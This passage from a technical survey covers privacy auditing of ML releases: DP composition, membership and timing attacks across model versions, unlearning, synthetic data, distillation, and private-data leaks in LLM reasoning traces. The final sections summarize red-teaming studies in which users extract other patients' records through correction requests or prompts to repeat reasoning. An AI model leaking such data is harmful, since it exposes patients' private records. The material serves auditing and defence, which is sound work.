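μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²).

For a patient whose record goes into every release, with μ = 1 each time, this gives:

| Releases | Combined μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Best accuracy at guessing a fair coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
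| 1 | 1 | 4.4 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 6.6 | 76% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 17.9 | 94% |

Simply adding the ε's would give 44 for ten releases. The exact total is lower, but ten borderline releases can still leave a patient with almost no protection. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which introduced the μ measure, calls μ = 1 borderline private and μ = 3 basically non-private.

*Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that the rule also holds when an analyst chooses each new computation, and its μ, after seeing the earlier outputs. If a hospital allows a total of μ = 2, the squares of the individual μ values can sum to at most 4. It could publish three versions at μ = 1, see how they perform, and then publish four more at μ = 0.5.

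Overlap matters because only the releases that use a patient's record count towards that patient's total. *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions (Long Version)* (2023) proves that if every release uses a different group of patients, the combined μ is the largest μ of any single release. Under the edit convention, the total can be higher, up to √(μᵢ² + μⱼ²) for the worst pair of releases, because editing a record may move it from one group to another.

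### Releases with the same noise

Now suppose the hospital publishes two noisy totals and reuses the noise. Let x be Anna's record, written as a vector of length at most 1, let S be the sum of all the other records, and let Z be Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. The hospital publishes

A = S + x + Z, and later, without Anna's record, B = S + Z.

Each release alone satisfies μ = 1, so an auditor who tests them separately will pass both. But subtracting them gives A − B = x, which is exactly Anna's record, or zero if she was never in the data. No finite ε bounds this leak, and the adversary doesn't need to know anything about the other patients.

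An audit of the pair would easily detect it. If the auditor made no wrong guesses in 1,000 runs on each side, they could conclude with 95% confidence that μ is at least 5.4, far above the 1.41 that seemed to follow from composition.

Composition fails here because the two releases share noise. *Gaussian Differential Private Bootstrap by Subsampling* (2025) states that each release must be private for every fixed value of the earlier outputs. Once A is fixed, B has no randomness left, since it must equal either A or A − x. Fresh noise would keep B random even to someone who already has A. B is also not post-processing of A, because the hospital computes B from the patient table and the secret noise.

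Partly shared noise falls between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between the noise in A and in B. For a record of length 1, the worst-case μ is √(2/(1 + ρ)) if both releases use the record and 1/√(1 − ρ²) if only one does.

| Correlation of the noise | μ, record in both releases | μ, record in only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fresh noise) | 1.41 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
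| 0.99 | 1.00 | 7.09 |
| 1 (same noise) | 1 | unlimited |

Sharing noise thus helps patients who stay but exposes those who join or leave. An auditor who plants the same canary in every version would miss this leak, and shared noise would even look safer than fresh noise.

A developer could make this mistake by rerunning DP-SGD with the same random seed, a common way to make experiments reproducible. If the starting weights, the noise and the rest of the batch are the same, the two models differ after one step by exactly η/B times Anna's clipped gradient. Later steps obscure this difference because the two runs compute gradients at different weights, but the composition rule still doesn't cover the pair.

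### Comparing a model before and after an update

Most published models have no noise at all, and attackers have used successive versions of them for years. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models*, start from a simple average. Suppose a hospital publishes the averages of 1,000 measurements over 10,000 patients, then again after 100 more patients arrive. Membership inference on an average works well only when there are many more measurements than patients, so the second release alone gives little away. With both releases, anyone can compute

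average of the 100 new patients = (10,100 × new average − 10,000 × old average)/100.

This is an average of 1,000 measurements over only 100 people, and membership inference on it can succeed.

For trained classifiers, Jagielski and colleagues compared the two models' losses on the target record, using either the difference between the losses or their ratio. Their adversary could query every version and see the probabilities it gave to each class, but did not know the architecture or weights. The ratio is better if the loss is a squared distance, because one gradient step on a record multiplies its loss by (1 − 2η)², where η is the learning rate. The difference is better if the loss is the distance itself, because the step then subtracts η from the loss.

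The experiments covered updates on pictures of clothes, CIFAR-10, shopping records and film reviews. With ten new clothing pictures in the update, the attack correctly told new training records from unused ones 79% of the time, compared with 52% for the best attack on the updated model alone. With 320 new pictures, accuracy fell to 70% because each picture had less influence. Larger changes in the data made new records easier to detect. When the updates replaced aeroplanes with cars and cats with birds, and the trainer used only the new data, the best attack's accuracy rose from 56% at the mildest shift to 69% at the strongest.

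After many updates, an attacker may want to know whether a record was added, or in which update. The Back-Front attack compares only the first and last models to determine whether it was added. The Delta attack compares each pair of neighbouring versions and picks the update with a large enough change in loss. On CIFAR-10 with eight updates, the best attack was right 38% of the time about both whether a record was added and, if so, in which update, against 6% for random guessing. When the attacker only had to determine whether a record was added, Delta did better on CIFAR-10, Back-Front did better on the shopping records, and they were about equal on the clothing data.

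These accuracies were measured in a setting that favors the attacker, who chose the threshold using a batch of records, half of which were members. Jagielski and colleagues got similar results when the attacker set the threshold on a model of its own, so the advantage doesn't depend on having that batch.

Their audit of DP-SGD is weaker evidence. The proved values of ε ranged from 0.12 to 1.09. When the trainer updated on new data only, the audit's lower bounds were within a factor of 2.0 to 3.6 of the proved values at several settings. When the trainer used old and new data together, every lower bound was zero. The confidence interval assumes independent trials, but the 400 trials at each setting were not independent because they came from 20 models with 20 records each.

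Michel and colleagues explain why neighbouring versions matter so much, using a published running average to which each of T batches adds n records. They prove that the best test for a record inserted at a known step uses only the averages just before and just after that step, because all the other releases cancel out of the calculation. Those two averages reveal the mean of the batch, in which the record is one of n, whereas in the final average it is one of nT. After 16 equal batches, the final average alone gives a signal a quarter as strong as the two averages do, relative to the variation in the data.

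They extended the idea to DP-SGD by assuming that batch gradients are roughly Gaussian. In audits of a simple clothing-image classifier, only their attack on the released weights kept the lower bound on ε above zero as the number of releases grew. The bound also varied a lot with the step at which the canary was inserted, so an auditor who tries only one insertion time may miss a leak at another.

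### Finding out when a record was in the data

Dates can themselves be sensitive. Suppose an online service retrains its model on recent queries. A user asks many medical questions during an illness, then asks the service to delete them after recovering. Someone who learns when those queries entered and left the training data also learns roughly when the user was ill.

In *Timing is Everything*, Fu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built an attack to recover such periods. The attacker can query every version and see the full class probabilities, but cannot insert data and knows nothing about the architecture, the training method or what each update changed. Access to old versions is sometimes realistic, since companies such as OpenAI have offered dated versions of their models side by side.

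The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker trains a model of its own on similar data and updates it repeatedly, adding some records and removing others. It records the model's confidence on known records after each update.
2. It trains a second network on these sequences to label each version as an entry, an exit or no change. The network looks at a few versions before and after the one it is labelling.
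3. It merges neighbouring labels of the same kind, keeps the most confident one, and pairs each exit with the entry before it. This rules out impossible histories, such as a record that leaves twice without returning.

Fu and colleagues tested three small language models across 80 updates and three image classifiers across 60. They scored the attack by F1, which combines the share of claimed membership dates that were right with the share of true dates that the attack found. The F1 was 84% to 91% for the language models and 71% to 80% for the image classifiers. For one language model, Pythia-70M on film reviews, the attack was right 81% of the time about the exact update at which a record entered.

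An attacker who always answers "member" can get a high F1, because records in these tests spent much of the time in the data. On Llama 3 with 3 billion weights, a simple attack on each version separately answered "member" almost every time. On one set of questions, it found 99.98% of the true dates and 59% of its claims were correct, which gives an F1 of 74%. The new attack reached 95%, a large gain of 21 percentage points, but smaller than a reader might assume from the 95% alone.

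Two other features of the tests make the attack look stronger than it might be in practice. Every record in the evaluation had been in the data at some point, so the tests do not measure how often the attack would wrongly infer that the developer had used someone's data. The models had also badly overfitted, which makes members easy to recognise. Pythia-70M classified 99% of its training sentences correctly but only 43% of the test sentences.

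The attacker did not need to imitate the target closely. Training its own models on a different dataset lowered the F1 by at most 5 points, and using a different architecture by about 2. Missing versions hurt much more:

| What the attacker could see (Pythia-70M) | F1 for membership dates |
|---|---|
| every version | 90% |
| a random half of the versions | 73% |
| a random quarter | 48% |

Fu and colleagues call the attack effective with half the versions, but on the same film reviews, the simple attack on each version separately had an F1 of 78% when it could see them all. Limiting access to old versions therefore seems to be a useful defence. Returning only labels, without probabilities, was not, since the F1 fell only from 91% to 88%. This is surprising because Jagielski and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who knows only whether each answer is right gains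 nothing from seeing the older model. However, their proof covers a single update, and a run of 80 right and wrong answers carries far more information.

DP-SGD worked best, reducing the F1 to 17% with a total ε of 10 over all the updates. Test accuracy fell from 43% to 38% for the film-review model, but from 72% to 41% for an image classifier.

### Deleting a record can reveal it

Machine unlearning creates the same problem in reverse. A good unlearning method produces a model close to one trained without Anna's record. This protects Anna from someone who sees only the new model, but someone who also kept the old model can compare the two for clues to what the developer removed. Even complete retraining does not prevent this, because the old copy remains in circulation.

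Fu and colleagues included deletions in every update they tested. Depending on the model, they removed records by training on deliberately wrong labels, by raising the model's loss on the record (gradient ascent), or by two newer methods, NPO and SCRUB. For Pythia-70M, the F1 stayed above 88% even when the attacker's models used a different deletion method from the target's. In one example they followed closely, the model's confidence on a record settled soon after the record was added but kept fluctuating after it was removed.

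These tests are good evidence that common shortcuts for unlearning leave a trace. They are weaker evidence about retraining from scratch, which they did not include. A model that has just been trained on a wrong label for Anna's record may behave oddly on that record because of that label.

Differential privacy offers a cleaner way to delete a record. If Anna's record was in the first version at μ = 1, and the hospital trains the second from scratch without it and with fresh noise, her total privacy loss stays at 1 because the second version adds nothing about her. Gradient ascent uses her record again to remove it, so the hospital has to count that step toward her total.

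### Adversaries who pool what they have

A threat model usually describes one attacker, but different attackers may hold the old and new versions of a model. In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) study attackers who share results. Some collude across stages. For example, one attacker poisons the training data so that another can later infer more from the finished model. Others collude by attacking the finished model together, with one attack supplying what another needs.

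In one test, an attacker tried to tell whether 45% or 55% of the people in a set of training photos were men. It was right 70% of the time when it used models trained independently of the target, though this varied widely between runs. Accuracy rose to 98% or more when a colluding attacker supplied copies of the target made by querying it. Collusion helped less in membership inference. Replacing half of the attacker's data with training images that a partner had reconstructed raised the true positive rate on one dataset from 1.5% to 3.5%, at a fixed low false positive rate. Replacing three quarters raised it only to 2.1%, perhaps because the errors in the reconstructions added up.

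To describe attackers consistently, Duddu and colleagues write a threat model as a tuple of seven sets. They remark that this form makes it possible to define an operation for combining two attackers, but they do not define one. The obvious candidate is to take the union of each pair of sets. Suppose a former employee of the hospital kept the final weights of version 1, and a customer can query version 2:

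| Set | Former employee | Customer | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | membership inference | membership inference | membership inference |
| Role | model trainer | client | trainer and client |
| Capability | follows the rules but uses all it sees | same | same |
| Optimisation | fixed queries | fixed queries | fixed queries |
| Knowledge of the model | white-box (final weights) | black-box (full probabilities) | both |
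| Interaction | unlimited | k queries | both |
| Knowledge of the data | part of the training set | similar data only | both |

The union of the two people's access tuples omits the most important fact here, that they hold different versions of the model. The same union could describe someone with the weights of both models, who is stronger than this pair, or someone with two kinds of access to a single model, who may be weaker. If two customers had identical access to different versions, their tuples would be the same and the union would match them, so combining the tuples would appear to add nothing.

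Recording access separately for each version fixes this. The pair then holds {(version 1, final weights), (version 2, probabilities)}, which is enough for the attack by Jagielski and colleagues. The employee calculates version 1's loss on Anna's record, and the customer calculates version 2's. If the loss on her record fell from 2.0 to 0.4, while the loss on similar unused records fell only from 2.0 to 1.5, her record was probably in the update.

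If both versions are trained using DP-SGD with μ = 1 and fresh noise, and Anna's data is in both, the combined μ for the two models is 1.41. If her data is only in version 2, the bound stays at 1, because it already covers an adversary who knows everything else. Neither bound holds if the two training runs share noise.

### What to specify for a release schedule

An auditor of the hospital's release schedule needs a list of every version the hospital has released or will release, including withdrawn versions and compressed copies. The list should include which groups of records were used for each version and when any were removed. Otherwise the auditor cannot work out which releases count towards a patient's total.

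The hospital must also state who holds each version, with what access, and which holders might plausibly share what they know. A partner clinic with downloaded weights and a customer with a query account may each look harmless. If they could cooperate, the audit has to give one adversary the outputs of both. (Combining different models to carry out a harmful task is a separate concern, which belongs to safety audits.)

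How long people keep access to a model depends on how it was released. The hospital cannot recall downloaded weights, so they stay in the threat model permanently. Switching off an old query service prevents new queries, so an attacker who becomes interested in Anna only afterwards cannot query the old model about her. But an attacker who saved the old model's answers about her can still compare them with the new model's.

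The hospital should document whether any two versions share noise, random seeds or batches. If the noise is fresh for each version, the auditor can add up the squares of the proved μ's for each patient. If it is shared, the auditor needs a new proof for the joint release. The auditor should also test the joint release with canaries that are added in one version and removed in another, giving the adversary all the versions at once.

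## Pipelines that release synthetic data, predictions or distilled models

A hospital can keep its model to itself and release only something made with it, such as artificial patient notes, answers to doctors' questions, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original. By the post-processing rule, the release leaks no more than the model would, provided the hospital does not use the patient records again to make it. If the model satisfies μ = 1, so do its artificial notes, however many the hospital publishes.

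The hospital cannot use the rule to calculate how much less the product leaks. The rule also gives no number if the hospital trained the model without differential privacy, as the developers did in most of the experiments below.

### Who controls the random input

A generator turns random input into synthetic records. *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data* (Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues, 2025) studies a very simple generator, which multiplies the input by a table of parameters to which the trainer has added Gaussian noise. If an outsider can choose the input, a single output can leak as much as the entire model. This is because one patient's record shifts the parameters in some direction, and in the worst case, when the input points in that same direction, the output reveals the whole shift. If the inputs are random and secret, a small number of synthetic records leaks less than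 the model.

In *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2026) proved that this advantage can survive no matter how many records the hospital publishes. Suppose each synthetic record is a single number, the sum of d random inputs each multiplied by its own parameter. These numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero, whose width depends only on the length of the parameter vector. Even an unlimited supply of records therefore reveals only the vector's length, not its direction.

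For records of k numbers each, unlimited release multiplies the privacy loss by roughly

C²/(d/k + C²),

where C is the greatest length the parameters can have before the trainer adds noise, in units of that noise. (Privacy loss here means Rényi divergence, which for Gaussian noise is proportional to μ².) With d = 1,000, k = 10 and C = 5, the factor is 25/125, or a fifth. Without a limit on C the advantage vanishes, because a change along a very long vector shows up almost fully in its length. The calculation is intractable for realistic generators such as language models, so auditors have to measure what their output leaks.

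### Traces in synthetic text

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, on film reviews or news articles with planted canaries, then had it write synthetic ones. They tested two kinds of attack that use only the synthetic text. The similarity attack finds the 25 synthetic texts closest to the canary and averages their similarity to it, based on either shared words or overall meaning. The bigram attack counts pairs of adjacent words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to calculate how probable the canary is. With each canary planted 12 times, the AUCs were:

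| Training data and canaries | Model itself | Bigram | Similarity, shared words | Similarity, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, ordinary canaries | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Film reviews, unusual canaries | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| News, ordinary canaries | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| News, unusual canaries | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Canaries needed 8 to 16 times as many copies in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model.

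A search for copied passages would have found almost nothing. In one test on film reviews, about 685,000 words of synthetic text contained an average of 0.1 eight-word sequences from each 50-word canary, whether or not the canary had been in the training data. For two-word sequences, the average was 29.6 when the canary had been in the training data and 28.0 when it had not.

Many small shifts in phrase counts can together reveal a canary. Suppose a phrase would normally appear 100 times in the synthetic text, with a standard deviation of 10, and the canary adds 3 appearances. That shift of 0.3 standard deviations is too small to detect from one phrase. If 100 independent phrases each shift by the same amount, the combined shift is 0.3 × √100, or 3 standard deviations.

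### Training a second model to find the traces

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, collected these scattered traces by training another language model on the synthetic text. Their audit at Google had six steps:

1. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights, to write internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely words. At 0.8 the emails look ordinary, and at 3 they are mostly gibberish. They made 6,000 of these canaries at each temperature and chose half at random for planting.
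2. They mixed 10 copies of each chosen canary into about 466,000 emails from Enron, replacing 6.4% of the real ones, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on the result with LoRA.
3. They audited the fine-tuned model. Each canary's score was the logarithm of its probability under this model minus the same figure for the original Gemma. They then measured how well the scores separated planted canaries from the other 3,000.
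4. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails in response to a generic prompt.
5. They trained a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on those emails.
6. They scored the original canaries on this second model, exactly as in step 3.

The paper's pseudocode for step 5 also includes the planted canaries in the second model's training data, which would ruin the audit because the model would learn them directly. In the written description, the second model trains only on the synthetic emails, and the low scores for canaries planted only three times are consistent with this.

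The hottest canaries show the gap between the model and its output most clearly:

| Attack on canaries with temperature 3, 10 copies each | Estimated μ | True positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| on the fine-tuned model | 7.17, the highest possible score | 100% |
| on the second model, trained on synthetic emails | 2.52 | 24.3% |
| on bigram counts in the synthetic emails | 0.18 | 1.5% |

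Mitchell and colleagues left out the similarity attack because Meeus and colleagues had found it weaker than the bigram attack. Keeping the model private clearly protected the canaries, but the second model still found a quarter of them, while the bigram attack did little better than guessing. The second model also completed some canaries from their first 50 tokens, so publishing only synthetic text does not rule out reconstruction.

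The μ of 2.52 probably overstates the leak, because Mitchell and colleagues picked the best threshold after seeing the results. If 430 planted canaries scored above all the unplanted ones, that alone would produce a μ of 2.52, but 3,000 unplanted canaries are too few to measure such a low false positive rate precisely. Detecting 24.3% of planted canaries at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to a μ of about 1.6.

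The comparison with the bigram attack isn't quite fair either. The new attack corrects for how probable each canary was to begin with by subtracting its score under the original Gemma. The bigram attack had no such correction here, whereas Meeus and colleagues had used four reference models to provide one. The advantage also depends on the canaries and the number of copies:

| Canaries | Copies | μ, second model | μ, bigram |
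|---|---|---|---|
| temperature 0.8 | 10 | 1.87 | 0.13 |
| temperature 2 | 10 | 2.50 | 0.16 |
| held-out Enron emails | 10 | 1.45 | 0.23 |
| random tokens | 10 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| temperature 0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| temperature 3 | 3 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With three copies of each canary, the second model detected at most 2.8% of the canaries in any group at a 1% false positive rate. A patient whose note appears once would probably be harder to detect, though a patient with ten near-identical notes might not be.

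An auditor of synthetic data should not simply reuse the canaries that work best on the model. Meeus and colleagues found that stranger canaries were easier to detect in the model but harder to detect in its output, because a model asked for a film review rarely writes anything like them. On film reviews, canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending raised the bigram attack's AUC to 0.76, from 0.67 for wholly artificial canaries. Real reviews had a slightly lower AUC of 0.74, but at a 1% false positive rate the attack detected more of them (10.1% against 6.9%). Mitchell and colleagues' hot canaries did well on both audits, perhaps because they come from the model's own distribution, which makes them easier for it to learn than random tokens.

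A high score in this audit shows that a particular set of synthetic emails reveals which canaries were in the training data. Mitchell and colleagues always generated 100,000 emails, so a hospital that publishes ten times as many notes would need to repeat the audit on the larger set.

### Noise in the answers

A hospital can also train its models without noise and add noise to each answer instead, which is called private prediction. The usual design splits the records among many "teacher" models. For each question, every teacher votes for a label, and the system adds Gaussian noise to the vote counts and returns the label with the highest noisy count. One patient's record can influence only one teacher, so it can change only one vote.

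Suppose 250 teachers choose between two diagnoses and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 40. If the vote is 130 to 120, the first diagnosis wins 57.0% of the time. If Anna's record changes one vote, so that the count is 129 to 121, the first diagnosis wins 55.6% of the time. One answer reveals very little about Anna, but an attacker who gets 1,000 fresh answers to the same question can distinguish the two cases with a μ of about 0.9. If the vote is 240 to 10, changing one vote makes almost no difference, and even repeated questions reveal almost nothing.

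Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, carried out the first audits of such systems. They tested four methods:

| Method | Who votes |
|---|---|
| PATE | models trained on random shares of the data |
| CaPC | models from separate institutions, each trained on its own fixed data |
| PromptPATE | copies of one language model, each with a different private example in its prompt |
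| Private-kNN | the records most similar to the question, drawn from a random sample; each votes for its own label |

The adversaries differed in what they could insert into the data and which questions they could ask. One added an ordinary record and repeatedly asked the same chosen question. A stronger one added a poisoned record, such as an image with the wrong label, and also repeated its question. The third poisoned the data but could see only the answers to ordinary questions, as when a developer uses the answers to train a public model.

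The adversary's control over the questions affected measured leakage the most. For all four methods, leakage was much lower when the adversary had to rely on ordinary questions. The teachers usually agree on these, and it is hard to make one record change a teacher's vote on many different questions.

The benefit of poisoning depended on the method. PATE assigns the record to a random share of the data, so its effect on the vote is hard to predict, and a mislabelled record leaked more than an ordinary one. In CaPC and PromptPATE, both kinds of record could reliably change a vote and leaked similar amounts. With ordinary questions, PATE leaked almost nothing, while PromptPATE leaked substantially because a malicious example in a prompt can make a teacher give the same answer to every question. Private-kNN leaked twice as much to adversaries who could choose any point in the space where it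 compares texts as to those who had to mislabel a real text.

These comparisons are more reliable than the exact values. Each answer leaks so little that a useful bound took about 100 million trials per question. Chadha and colleagues could not retrain the teachers that often, so for three of the methods they estimated the distribution of votes and simulated votes from it. PromptPATE did not need this estimate because its teachers always give the same answer to the same prompt. The researchers measured the leakage of each answer as Rényi divergence, which can be added up over many answers, but they plotted it as ε using a conversion that is valid only for upper bounds.

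Chadha and colleagues suggest storing each answer and returning it when someone repeats the question. This stops an attacker from averaging out the noise by asking the exact same question many times, though slight rewordings might get around it. An audit report on private prediction should therefore state how many questions the system will answer and whether it recognises repeated ones.

### What a student model reveals about its teacher's data

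Distillation is the training of a new model, the student, on the answers of another model, the teacher. Some developers have treated it as a privacy measure because the student is never trained on the private records. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They trained 100 copies of the whole pipeline, some with a given record in the teacher's data and some without, and checked which group the real student resembled more closely on that record.

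Distillation made records harder to detect on average but gave some little protection. For the 5% of records that benefited least, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and less than 5 on shopping records. A developer who reports only the average would miss these records.

The student can pick up information about a private record from the teacher's predictions on other inputs. In one example, the teacher was trained either with or without a photo of a red parrot. An attack that used only the predictions for ten other images, just two of which showed birds, was right 73% of the time about whether the parrot photo was included. Several of the ten images had similar red tones, and a teacher trained on the parrot photo gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

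Attacks on the student worked better than attacks on the teacher's answers used to train it, although the student cannot contain more information about the teacher's data than those answers. Training had combined the information into a form that was easier to detect, which is also why a second model works well for auditing synthetic text. Jagielski and colleagues found that removing near-duplicates shared by the teacher's and student's data reduced the risk, and that distillation gave little protection to the student's own training data.

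Distilled language models also leak information about their teachers' training data. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared six distillation methods. The best membership inference attacks on the teachers had AUCs between 0.93 and 0.98. Attacks on the students had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the method, even though the students' training data did not overlap with the teachers'. The students also reproduced 11.35% of the samples that their teachers had memorized.

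Membership and memorization are separate claims, so each needs its own test. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, membership inference worked better on creative writing and open questions, while text extraction worked better on classification and questions about a supplied passage. Overall attack accuracy can also hide differences in how well models protect members. *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) found that attacks had similar accuracy on teacher and student models, but the students protected members less well and non-members better.

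A newer form of distillation trains a student model on its own answers. For each answer, the teacher model, which also receives a confidential reference answer, shows which words it would have ranked higher at each point. A hospital could train a diagnostic model this way, giving doctors' private annotations only to the teacher.

*Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) showed that a distilled model, the student, still reveals which records its teacher was trained on. The usual attack measures the probability the student gives to the reference answer, but the student was never trained to reproduce that answer. On one mathematics model, this attack had an AUC of only 0.52. The paper's own attack samples eight new answers from the student, then looks for words to which the student gives a higher probability than any of eight reference models trained without the record. Only about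 7% of the words met this criterion in that experiment.

Across 15 student models trained on mathematics, medicine or programming, the new attack had an average AUC of 0.875. The best older attack on each student averaged 0.614 when it used the reference answers and 0.826 when it used the student's new answers, so most of the improvement came from switching to the new answers. The attacker needed the record and its reference answer, the teacher, the original student model, the training settings and similar data. The result supports a claim about individual records, but only against an adversary who has all of these.

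### When only a dataset-level test works

An artist may want to know whether a company trained an image generator on their pictures when the public can use only a distilled version. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, studied this question for diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image through many small corrections. Companies often distill these models into students that need only one step. In the experiments, each student trained on 100,000 images generated by its teacher and none of the teacher's own training images.

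Three record-level tests distinguished the teacher models' training images from unused ones better than chance. On the student models, all three did little better than random guessing, whether the images were small photographs, human faces or animal faces.

A dataset-level test still worked. It compares three collections: the disputed images, images from the same source that the company certainly did not use, and new images from the student. The auditor repeatedly draws random subsets and measures how far each of the first two collections is from the student's images. The measure, called maximum mean discrepancy, is based on the average similarity k between pairs of images:

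MMD² = average k within set 1 + average k within set 2 − 2 × average k between the sets.

If the disputed images are closer to the student's output in most draws, the test flags the teacher as having trained on at least some of them. It was right every time in the main experiments where all the disputed images came from the training data, and about 92% of the time when only 30% did. With just 600 disputed images and 1,200 unused ones, its accuracy was 83%.

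As in a zero-run audit, the unused images must be comparable to the disputed ones. Li and colleagues ensured this by splitting each dataset at random before training, but an artist's only unpublished work might be newer or in a different style. If the images are comparable, a positive result supports the claim that the disputed collection influenced the teacher, but it can't show which pictures did.

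The failed record-level tests do not establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that the students retain nothing about individual training images, because those tests were designed for models trained directly on the disputed images. The older attacks in Lu and colleagues' study also did poorly until they were applied to text the student had generated. Jagielski and colleagues' attack on image classifiers likewise used copies of the entire pipeline, including the distillation step. A similar attack on one-step generators might recover some information about single images. For now, there is a usable test for a collection of several hundred pictures, such as an artist's, but not for a single image, such as a patient's scan.

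## Reasoning traces and messages between agents

A hospital that uses a language model to answer patients' questions has to give the model patient records while it works. The hospital may put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes for the model. The model can reveal these records even if it never trained on them, so the ε of DP-SGD does not limit this kind of leak.

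Suppose Anna asks the hospital's assistant to book a follow-up appointment. Before answering, the model may write a reasoning trace, a run of working notes. It may also call a tool, such as the hospital calendar, and read the result. In a multi-agent system, where several language-model agents divide up a task, a coordinating agent may pass Anna's request to a scheduling agent. The agents may save notes in a shared memory, and the software around them usually keeps logs. All of this text is intermediate state, like the checkpoints of a training run, and different people may see different parts of it:

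| Intermediate text | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | the user, if the interface displays it; the operator; the model itself in later turns, if the conversation history keeps it |
| Tool call | the company that runs the tool |
| Message between agents | the receiving agent and whoever operates it |
| Shared memory | every agent with access, sometimes in later sessions too |
| Logs | the operator's staff and any outside logging service |

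An auditor who reads only the final answers is assuming that no adversary sees any of this.

### Private data in reasoning traces

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested models as personal assistants that hold a user's data and must decide what to share. They invented 20 user profiles with 26 fields each, such as age and health conditions, and eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table. For every combination, they asked the model for one field, which it should share only if the situation called for it. They also told the model to use placeholders instead of real values in its reasoning.

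The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained real private data, and at most 5.4% contained a placeholder. When the researchers examined 100 leaking traces by hand, they found that about three quarters of the leaks were simple recall. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model wrote it down and then reasoned about whether to share it.

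Private data in a reasoning trace can reach an outsider even if the interface hides the trace. On average, the models tested continued reasoning inside the final answer in 5.6% of outputs. An attacker can also add a line to the prompt asking the model to repeat its reasoning. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one private field that asking the model to repeat its system prompt had not.

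When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers without improper disclosures rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning traces with private data also rose, by about 12 points. An auditor who saw only the answers would conclude that more reasoning improves privacy. Removing private values from the trace before the model answered cut appropriate sharing by 8 points on average and improved the privacy of answers by only 3.

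The experiments used only open models, partly because many commercial providers do not show raw traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that access keys and other sensitive data also appeared in the hidden traces of commercial models. Those traces came from real sessions that had been published online.

### Answer leaks, hidden leaks and exposure

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, studied how Apertus, an open Swiss language model, and five other model families respond when one patient asks about another. The system prompt described a service such as a hospital portal and included one synthetic record each for the logged-in user, a target and a bystander, with an instruction never to give the user anyone else's data. The attacker was the logged-in user, who knew the target's name and could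 send only ordinary requests of a sentence or two. Nothing outside the model filtered its output.

Some requests asked for the target's data directly, while others gave a false social security number for the target and asked the model to correct it. With reasoning switched off, the smaller Apertus model revealed the target's data in response to 26% of direct requests and 96% of correction requests.

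Four of the six families can reason before answering. For these, Otroshi Shahreza separated three results:

- an answer leak, where protected data appear in the visible answer;
- a hidden leak, where they appear only in the reasoning;
- exposure, where they appear in either.

The rates below are percentages of complete replies to 630 requests. They exclude the larger Apertus model because it rarely reasons unless the tester starts its reasoning for it.

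| Model, reasoning on | Answer leak | Hidden leak | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79 | 7 | 87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen3 32B | 23 | 27 | 50 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75 | 13 | 89 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0 | 49 | 50 |

Hidden leaks ranged from 3% to 49%. Gemma 4 31B and Olmo 3.1 32B look equally safe if only their answers are checked, but Olmo exposed protected data in half of its replies. Turning on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut answer leaks from 55% to 42% but raised total exposure to 65%. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any model tested with it.

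A hidden leak harms the target only if someone sees it. Otroshi Shahreza tested one route, in which the reasoning stays in the conversation history. After a first reply with a hidden leak, the target's record was removed from the system prompt, and the user asked what the model had found. Olmo 3 7B repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 second answers, Apertus 8B in 2 of 22 and Qwen3 8B in 2 of 107. The other four models never did. This route can therefore expose records, but does so fairly rarely. An interface that displays the reasoning would expose far more.

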